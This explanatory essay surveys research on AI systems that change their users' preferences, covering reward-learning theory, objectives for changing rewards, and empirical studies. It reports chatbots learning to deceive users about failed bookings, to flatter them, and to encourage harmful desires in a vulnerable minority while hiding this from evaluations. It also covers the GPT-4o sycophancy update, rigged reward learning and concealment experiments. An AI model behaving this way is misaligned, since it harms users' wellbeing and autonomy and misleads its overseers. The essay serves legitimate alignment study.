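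No number of harmless trials can prove that a state is stable, because a single later example could still show that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues partly supports this, since it detected no effect on party identification. But an assistant that someone confides in every day may face much less competition than a political post does.

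Armstrong and Gorman identify another weakness, discussing a mobile game in which an agent matches a new player against a stronger one who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, wrongly concludes that the sword made the difference, and buys it. The designers could protect the player's opinion of the swords by predicting purchases from the opinion held before the match. This works if the rest of what the player learns is unrelated to that opinion. But if the match also teaches the player that the best opponents carry flashy swords, and the designers have classed this as ordinary knowledge of the game, the agent could still increase predicted purchases through that knowledge by choosing the same opponent.

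More generally, if a protected variable is correlated with something that still affects the reward, an agent may act as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable. In the discussion below the post, the researchers who had proposed the concept agreed that an agent could still influence a variable as a side effect, even without a control incentive. They adopted the word "instrumental" partly to make this clear. Designers could protect more variables, but each added protection leaves the agent with fewer ways to be useful.

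### What the designers would need to know

To apply the method, designers need a causal diagram that separates a person's values from everything else about them, and some way to observe those values. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult, and that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

Even with a correct diagram, experiments generally cannot measure the required effects beyond a single step. Suppose a good recommendation makes Alice visit the site more often. The extra visits increase her clicks directly, which should count, but they also expose her to more posts that change her preferences, and the effect of that change should not count. The calculation therefore needs the clicks Alice would make if she visited more often but had the preferences she would have developed by visiting only as often as under the default. No experiment can measure this,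 because Alice cannot visit at both rates at once.

A simulator can run the same simulated Alice twice with the same random events and combine the results, but the score is then only as good as the simulator. The simpler approach of freezing a model of Alice's preferences has a similar problem, since the model has to predict what she would have clicked on before earlier posts affected her. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if offered alone. The reader who proposed the panda example pointed out that using only one post per user would leave much less training data.

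### Learning values without influencing them

An agent that learns what its user values, instead of starting with a fixed reward, can also gain by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A child who has adopted the goal of becoming a banker gets 10 points for achieving it, while one who has adopted the goal of becoming a doctor gets only 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if that meant losing a point, because 9 is still more than 1, although the lost point makes the outcome worse by either goal.

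Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if no policy can change the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. The child's process is riggable. But an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the switch, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

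They therefore propose a stronger condition. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter. If $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $\mu$ is a possible state of the world, the probability of a reward function $R$ must take the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

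The agent's experience can change its beliefs about which world it is in, but it cannot change which reward function is right in that world. The child's process would qualify if the parents were certain to agree, since asking either one would then reveal the same fact.

In one of their simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, its objective gave equal weight to the two careers, so it could go directly to the banker's money and expect 4.9 points. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable process earned 0.9. An assistant could similarly avoid asking Alice whether she had changed her mind.

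Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written down and put in an envelope an hour later if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, with the reward function as the delicate state.

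The condition works well for values that exist before the agent arrives. It works badly if an assistant helps Daniel learn to love jazz, because the assistant would have to keep serving the preferences he would have had without it. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that if people can modify the learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. People would therefore have to settle much in advance, including matters on which they might later want to correct the system.

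A path-specific objective that updates its starting point is more flexible because it does not penalise Daniel's new interest and lets the assistant recommend jazz once he has it. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that removing an incentive to change people is often better than creating one to keep them the same, since good arguments change people too. But the objective would not reward a music teacher for inspiring a love of music, so any growth it allows has to come from the user or occur as a side effect.

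### Applying the idea to language models

Language models make the problem more pressing, because a system can influence someone in many more ways through conversation than by choosing which posts to show them. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggested using causal influence diagrams to study manipulation by such systems, but noted that nobody had yet investigated how to reduce it in language agents. There still seems to be no published attempt to train a chatbot on a path-specific objective. Such training would require simulating how Alice would have replied if the conversation had left her values unchanged, and then scoring the chatbot on that simulated conversation.

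A related method does not need such a simulation. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. Suppose Alice's assistant could soothe her now to make her easier to satisfy next month. Her satisfaction next month would not reinforce the soothing, so the assistant would have no incentive to learn it unless the overseer approved. This protects Alice only if the overseer recognises what the assistant is doing. If Alice is the overseer, the assistant may learn to say whatever wins her immediate approval. The results from population-based training also suggest that a longer-term incentive can return if developers choose between versions of the assistant by their long-term results.

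These methods also may not remove a language model's intentions, because the proofs concern agents that are optimal for a known objective, and a trained model may not have learned the objective its developers used. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments that altered the goals, personas and information in a model's instructions to see what caused it to conceal things. All three affected concealment, but the experiments did not identify a deceptive objective belonging to the model itself. A model told to play a profit-maximiser concealed more even when concealment worked against profit. Developers who train an assistant on a path-specific objective would know that it does not reward changing Alice's values, but they would still have to test whether the assistant tries to change them.

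## Eight objectives for an AI system whose user's preferences can change

Path-specific objectives and the penalty on recommender systems both score a system's actions by the preferences a person would have had in some default case. Designers could instead use the preferences the person has now, or will have later, or some combination. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such choices in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, which supplied the case of Alice. They assume the designer already knows how every possible action would change the person and only has to decide what the system should maximise.

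### A reward function that can change

Their model is called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function, while a DR-MDP has a family of them, $R_\theta$, one for each "cognitive state" $\theta$ that the person could be in. The rule for what happens next is

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

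so the system's action $a_t$ can change both the person's surroundings, $s$, and the person, $\theta$.

The cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person would score an action, such as values, beliefs, moods and hunger. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because developers' methods for inferring what people want cannot separate these influences. A change in $\theta$ is therefore not always a value change in the sense used so far.

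A single event can now have several scores. Alice can say on Monday how she would score a burger on Friday, and by Friday she may score it differently. Let $r_t(\theta)$ be the score that the person would give to step $t$ if they were in cognitive state $\theta$, whether or not they are in it at the time. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta)\right]$$

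for every $\theta$ that the person could reach. If some policy does, all the person's possible selves agree on it and nobody has to choose between them.

To define influence, the researchers assume that the system has an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which it always does nothing. The "natural reward evolution" is the probability distribution over the paths $\theta$ could take under that policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, so an objective creates an influence incentive if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

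$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

### Bob and Derek

Two small examples reveal a weakness in every objective. In the first, a system can show Bob a conspiracy video, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Under each outlook, Bob scores the system's actions as follows.

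| Who is scoring | Doing nothing | Showing a conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because original Bob never wants to see the videos, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop being one.

The second example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. To complete the example, suppose that the ambitious Derek gives 5 points to each step spent as a poet and 0 to any other.

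The table below lists the eight objectives and the best policy for each. Where several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues list the one that looks worst. The totals are expected values over $H$ steps, where $H > 2$.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$ | Shows the videos | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | Shows the videos | Encourages him until the last step |
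| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | Leaves original Bob alone, keeps converted Bob converted | Encourages him |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)$ | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, using only policies that keep the natural reward evolution | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
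| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$, one step at a time | Leaves original Bob alone, keeps converted Bob converted | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No total: every $\theta$ must prefer the policy to inaction or be indifferent | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

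### Letting the changed person judge

Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

With Bob, the first video costs 100 points because original Bob judges it. Converted Bob judges the rest and gives each of them 100. Showing a video at every step therefore earns

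$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200,$$

while doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three steps, the videos win by 100 to 30, and over ten steps by 800 to 100.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this result because, if the numbers are right, converted Bob gains more than original Bob loses. But this assumes that points mean the same thing to both Bobs and that a designer can add them together. One could argue that if original Bob really dreads being converted, his −100 is too small and should grow with the horizon. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and neither would have a reason to stop.

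Real-time reward can even override a preference on which all of a person's selves agree. In another of the paper's examples, the person initially gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence. Influence puts them in a different cognitive state, where they give 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. In both states they would rather the system did nothing. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points, but influencing them nine times and then stopping earns $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$, because all the scores are higher in the second state.

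Final reward scores the whole history by the preferences the person ends up with. This is appealing because people often understand a choice better in hindsight. But it can also reward the system for changing the preferences used for scoring, even with a horizon of one step. Showing Bob a video scores 100 under his converted preferences, while doing nothing scores 10 under his original ones. With Derek, the best policy is to encourage him at every step except the last. Stopping then lets his ambition return, and the ambitious Derek approves of all the time he spent unhappy. The paper compares final reward to training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a response.

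### Holding on to the first set of preferences

Initial reward scores all the system's actions by the preferences the person starts with. It appears safe because later preference changes do not alter the scores. It is the formal counterpart of asking the earlier self. Developers come close to it if they learn what a user wants and then train a system to maximise that over a long period. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from their behaviour, is similar if observing people doesn't change what they want.

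The objective protects Bob if the system learns his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one by then, the system shows him the videos at every step, and converts him again if he happens to return to his original outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob about his preferences again every month might not help, because once converted he would ask for more videos each time.

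A system can also lock in people's preferences by limiting what they try. The paper describes a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which a player works with a robot. The player likes carrying out finished soups and has no interest in putting onions into pots, but doing either task makes the player like it more. A robot that maximised initial reward would block the player from handling onions, even when this lowered the team's score, because the player might start to enjoy the task.

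Derek's case shows that initial reward can also create an incentive to change someone's preferences. The best way to satisfy Derek's original ambition is to make him a poet, but becoming one makes him dislike the life. With the illustrative numbers, ten steps of poetry score +50 under initial reward and −100 under the preferences he has while living through them. Initial reward would still give +50 if he rated each step at −1,000. It therefore puts no limit on how unhappy a system can make someone while serving a goal they no longer have.

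*Static vs dynamic alignment*, a paper from an Oxford research programme, argues that an AI system should follow what a person wants now, not what they wanted when developers trained it. Carroll and colleagues work out a version in which the system makes a new plan at each step using the person's current preferences. This system still keeps Bob converted once he has converted. It encourages Derek while he is ambitious and stops once he is unhappy, but by then his ambition is about to return, so the cycle starts again.

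### Using the preferences that inaction would produce

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. This avoids freezing the person's preferences at their starting point. It resembles both the 2022 penalty on recommender systems and the path-specific objective. It works in Bob's case because he would have kept his original outlook.

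This objective fails with Derek because he would have stayed ambitious. Becoming a poet is still a success by the preferences he would have had without the assistant, so the assistant makes him a poet. The baseline determines how the system scores its actions but does not stop it from changing the person. The objective also leaves out helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

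Constrained real-time reward, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, restricts the system to policies that leave the person's preferences on their natural course. Among these, the system picks the one with the highest real-time reward. Neither Bob nor Derek is harmed. An assistant could still book Alice's train tickets if this did not change what she wants. But it could not teach or give therapy if either would alter her preferences, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is inaction.

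### One step at a time, or one chosen self

Myopic reward counts only the current step, so the system gains nothing by making the person easier to please later. Most deployed recommenders work roughly this way, predicting engagement with the next item. A myopic system leaves original Bob alone, because that scores 10 and showing him the videos scores −100. It keeps showing the videos to converted Bob, because that now scores 100 and stopping scores −100. It also encourages Derek, because his unhappiness comes later.

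Privileged reward scores every step by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct. Examples include Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and methods that try to correct people's ratings for cognitive biases. The result may be fine if the designers choose well, but the formula doesn't help them choose. Even a choice that looks reasonable can defeat itself. For example, if the designers privilege the ambitious Derek's preferences, the system turns him into the unhappy Derek.

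The comparisons with existing practice depend on how one interprets it. Standard chatbot training resembles final reward if each step is treated as a word fragment that may sway the reader, and myopic reward if each step is treated as a complete reply. The comparisons also assume that the training data reveal each person's cognitive state, that everyone changes in the same way, and that the training covers enough different people. Otherwise the learned reward mixes the preferences of many people at many times. Carroll and colleagues argue that it would then act like privileged reward for a self that nobody chose, which is unlikely to be an improvement.

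### Acting only when every self agrees

The last objective, also their own proposal, permits influence if all of a person's possible selves accept it. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t(\theta)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t r_t(\theta)\right] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

From the policies that pass, the designers pick one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. The test for passing comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if nobody would do better by leaving it. It extends Pettigrew's requirement that people approve of a nudge both before and after it to every self the person could become. Points don't have to mean the same thing to different selves, because each self compares only its own two totals.

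In Bob's case only inaction passes. Suppose a policy shows him an average of $k$ videos over $H$ steps. Original Bob's total is

$$10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k,$$

compared with $10H$ for inaction, so he loses 110 points for every video. Converted Bob's total is $-100H + 200k$, so he gains 200 for each, but his gain cannot make up for original Bob's loss. The condition holds only if $k = 0$. With Derek, the unhappy self similarly vetoes any encouragement.

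The objective sometimes allows action. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would then prefer whichever career the system had promoted, but Taylor's present and possible future selves all agree that staying undecided is worst. The objective therefore permits either form of persuasion and gives no basis for choosing between them. A company that earned commission from a cookery school could have its system steer Taylor towards cooking for that reason and still comply.

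The objective would probably be too strict for most real cases because it gives every reachable self a veto, including selves that only a manipulative system would create. Suppose a recommender could offer Bob a statistics course that original Bob would enjoy and converted Bob would hate. The objective would rule out the course even if Bob had never seen a conspiracy video and never would. Giving a system more ways to change people can therefore leave it with fewer ways to help them, since each new self it could create might object.

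### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the system's planning horizon can help but can also make things worse. Real-time reward, for example, protected Bob when the system planned only two steps ahead.

A shorter horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. It also gives the system less time to make up the reward it loses while changing someone. The paper proves a general result for cases in which a person can change only once, the change is permanent and actions have no random effects. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it by any fixed amount, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. As in the example of the assistant soothing Alice, the system loses a fixed amount of reward by bringing about the change, while the reward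 it gains keeps growing with the horizon.

But even a system that plans only one step ahead can score more by taking an action that changes its user. Clickbait gets more engagement than honest news the first time but makes users lose trust in the site. Suppose the system scores 3 points for showing clickbait to a trusting user and 2 for showing news. After clickbait, the user yields no points at the next step and then trusts the site again. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait. A system that plans two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait scores 5, while starting with clickbait scores only 3. If it replans at every step, it always shows news and averages 2 points a step, compared with 1.5 for the system that plans one step ahead.

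Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to reveal the harm of clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to make users addicted. The incentive to influence users can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, a form of influence is impossible at a horizon of one, possible but not worthwhile from two to five, optimal from six to 15, and not worthwhile again from 16.

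Designers may also misjudge how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. If a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the results of its latest recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will eventually reach the same policy as one trained to plan for the whole session, even though it looks myopic because it makes only one choice at a time. Real users and platforms keep changing, so nobody knows how closely deployed recommenders match that policy.

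### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would probably side with original Bob, which suggests looking for an objective that always protects the person's original outlook. Carroll and colleagues test this idea by changing the story but not the mathematics behind it.

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. Tired Diana gives 10 points to inaction and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 to inaction and 100 to a nudge, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case.

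If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no objective that uses only the numbers and transitions can produce both choices. Any such objective that leads the system to get Diana to exercise also leads it to convert Bob. A designer could write a separate objective for each case, but a general-purpose assistant may meet thousands of such cases, too many for anyone to write an objective for each.

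One can dispute the verdict on Diana, because tired Diana has said that she doesn't want nudges, and overriding her may be paternalistic. The paper marks her case as hard to assess. Her case also differs from Bob's in that Bob seems to acquire false beliefs, while Diana only gains energy. A model that separated beliefs and moods from values could distinguish the two cases.

But separating them would not distinguish Daniel from Elsa, whose values both change. A designer who learned their reward functions could get the same numbers for both, because the formal structure, like the recommender penalty, leaves out how the change happened.

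Data from real people can be ambiguous in a similar way. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes two groups of participants whose moral judgements became more predictable over several sessions and depended on fewer features of each case. An AI system should arguably ignore this change if the participants had stopped paying attention to some of the information, but follow it if they had worked out what they cared about.

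### Adding more to the state

One could reply that the model leaves out relevant information that designers should add. If they made the person's cognitive state part of the ordinary state, with a single reward function for the enlarged state, they would still have to decide how to score a step during which the person's preferences change. The obvious choice is to use the preferences at the start of the step, but that is the real-time reward objective, under which the system converts Bob.

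Designers could go further and include the whole history in the state. Carroll and colleagues prove that, given an objective $U$ that scores complete histories, designers can always restate a DR-MDP this way as an ordinary Markov decision process. The reward is zero until the end, when the system receives $U$ for the full history. The same policies are optimal in both versions. Designers can therefore write the problem in standard form even when preferences change, but someone has to choose $U$ first.

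This result also limits what Diana's case shows. If the history recorded what the system told Bob, the two cases would differ, and $U$ could be defined to give no credit for changes caused by deception. The argument therefore leaves open a formal specification of legitimacy, but shows that it would need information about how people change. Someone would still have to decide which methods are acceptable and make sure that the system could not hide the others. The researchers doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice.

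### What the examples leave out

Bob and Derek are toy examples with made-up preferences. They are enough for the paper's main purpose, since one failure shows that an objective is not safe in every case. They do not show how often the objective would fail with real users, and an objective that rarely fails might still be the best available. The researchers also used their own judgement to decide which policies are acceptable, and they invite readers to disagree.

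Several of the definitions depend on an inaction policy, but a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, the researchers treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They say designers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define, which is sensible but doesn't supply a baseline. A company could also abuse the choice by defining inaction as leaving its present feed in place. If that feed was bad enough, a great deal of influence could count as unambiguously desirable.

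The model also can't directly represent meta-preferences. Its reward functions score what the system does and what happens in the world, but not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting them score such changes too. Daniel could then welcome a love of jazz that came from listening but reject the same love if it came from a drug.

A deeper assumption is that some reward function describes a person well at any given moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the main methods for training AI systems on human preferences all make this assumption. A DR-MDP makes it too, but with several reward functions instead of one. Kanwal and Tran similarly object that the DR-MDP does not separate the layers into which they sort preferences.

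Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly repeated the diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method behind most chatbots, acknowledges that preferences constantly drift and that modelling them reduces many considerations to one number. Tomašev and colleagues find that developers still treat preferences as fixed, either by choosing one set of values as a permanent target or by aiming a personalised assistant at whatever the user currently seems to want. No published objective yet seems to give acceptable results for Bob, Derek and Diana unless someone first decides which of their selves to trust. Kanwal and Tran propose a different approach, letting people's meta-preferences limit what the optimiser may do.

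## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Bob and Derek are fictional, but developers have trained real chatbots on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that people give after reading a reply, which is close to final reward. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and a pleased user has often been well served. But a chatbot trained on them could also learn to please people in ways that harm them. It could change what they do, what they believe, or what they care about for its own sake. Only the last is a value change, and it is the hardest to observe.

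### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then started a new round. They did this in each of four settings.

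| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire they already had, such as taking drugs | Encourage the desire and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Hearing that a booking had gone through, since they could not see the booking tool fail | Claim success, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice | Conversations in which they tried something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoyed it | Play down the risks so that they would try it |
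| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The original model had behaved well in most of these situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, changed in the same way.

The settings involve different kinds of influence. The booking assistant gave users a false belief. The adviser changed what users did, and they rated the adviser well because they enjoyed the result, much as Pettigrew's adoptive father would be grateful for the nudge. The therapist mostly supported a desire the user already had. None of this demonstrates a value change, because the simulated users had no values that could outlast the conversation.

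In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad advice. Williams and colleagues then tested the therapy setting with only a minority of users who did so, and whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify them when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

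Some made-up numbers show why such a small group is enough. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of sensible advice, while only 10% of the vulnerable users do, and these figures are reversed for harmful encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice has an average approval rate of

$$0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.1 = 88.4\%.$$

Encouraging everyone would reduce this to 11.6%, but encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it to 90%. Optimisation therefore rewards distinguishing between the two groups, and a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement.

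Standard tests can miss this too. Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots for toxic language and for sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ, presumably because the test questions did not resemble conversations with those users.

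The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This is weak evidence about the model's intentions, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply. But it suggests that a reviewer who relied on the reasoning could be falsely reassured. Adding safety data to training and having other language models filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but not others, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

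Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so their experiments don't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. They also acknowledge that their advice setting is unrealistic. Their argument depends only on a small minority of real users giving such ratings.

The results also raise a problem for proposals to make systems myopic. Each conversation in the therapy setting was a single exchange, so the chatbot had no future ratings to plan for. It still learned to give harmful advice, because the people it harmed approved of the advice immediately.

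### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a milder version of this problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

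Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so we cannot say how much of the shift they caused.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million.

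Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

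The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings used in the update's training. If a model learns to win approval by flattery, a trial that measures approval will make the flattery look like an improvement. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of user approval.

OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. Its written standard for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not been checking for it before each release.

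It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later find tiresome. But Alice's assistant also maximised long-term satisfaction, and the gains from soothing her came in the long term. A company that takes this approach would need another way to tell whether users are satisfied because the chatbot served them well or because it changed what satisfies them.

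OpenAI's accounts describe the model's behavior but don't establish how its users changed. Some users may have acted on its encouragement or come away with false beliefs. A few days of flattery could also have strengthened values that someone already held, but nobody measured this.

### Moral verdicts in conversations with Claude

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues deals more directly with values. They define a distorted value judgement as one that is inauthentic to the person's own values. They looked mainly for conversations that could lead to such distortion because users handed moral judgements over to the chatbot. In a moderate case, a user might regularly ask whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user might trust only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

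Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports severe potential for distorted value judgements in about one conversation in 2,100, moderate potential in about one in 210 and mild potential in about one in 70. These figures are approximate because another version of Claude rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a mild case rated as moderate would still pass this check.

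Many of the severe cases were about romantic relationships. Users described a partner's behaviour, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the user to leave. It didn't help users work out what they valued in a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. If we judged self-determination by who takes the initiative, most of these users would seem self-determined.

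Asking a chatbot for a moral verdict is not necessarily a problem, though. People also take moral questions to friends, parents and priests, and Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone in an abusive relationship may need to hear that it is abusive. We can't tell just from who asked and who answered whether the answer helped the person recognize their own values or replaced them.

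The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. They warn that there may still have been some, since they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation.

This method would be especially likely to miss a real value change. If Claude persuaded someone to care less about loyalty and more about independence, that person might have no regrets to express. Their later judgements would also be authentic to their new values, so the definition would not count them as distorted. The method is better at finding people whose judgements no longer match their values than people whose values have changed.

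Regret also affects users' ratings. Users gave unusually high approval to conversations with potential for distortion. When there were signs that distortion had occurred, approval in the sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations fell below average for distorted value judgements and actions but stayed above average for distorted beliefs.

The fall is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well. The result for beliefs is more worrying, because people who had adopted a false belief mostly continued to hold it and so had no reason to complain. A thorough value change would probably resemble this case.

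Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with that model. This is more common than training the chatbot directly on thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them.

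In this test, letting the preference model choose from more replies had little effect on how often it selected one that took over the user's judgement, whereas selecting by raw approval might have made such replies more common. The prompts were unlike ordinary use and the automated grader was inconsistent, so a larger effect in either direction remains possible.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

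Observational data can't show what people would have thought without the chatbot, so Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments at Google DeepMind and Google for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define rational persuasion as influence through facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence that people can examine, and manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

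On this definition, manipulation always causes a "process harm", even when it doesn't work, because it fails to respect the person's reasoning. It causes an "outcome harm" only if it changes what the person believes or does to their detriment. Akbulut and colleagues measured the process and the outcome separately.

They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. Both the chatbot and the cards argued for one side.

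The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative techniques. In the other, they did not ask for manipulation and told it not to deceive people or invent information. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to support a cause. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants did not learn this until the end.

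To measure the process, the researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when the researchers had asked it to be manipulative and in 8.8% when they had not.

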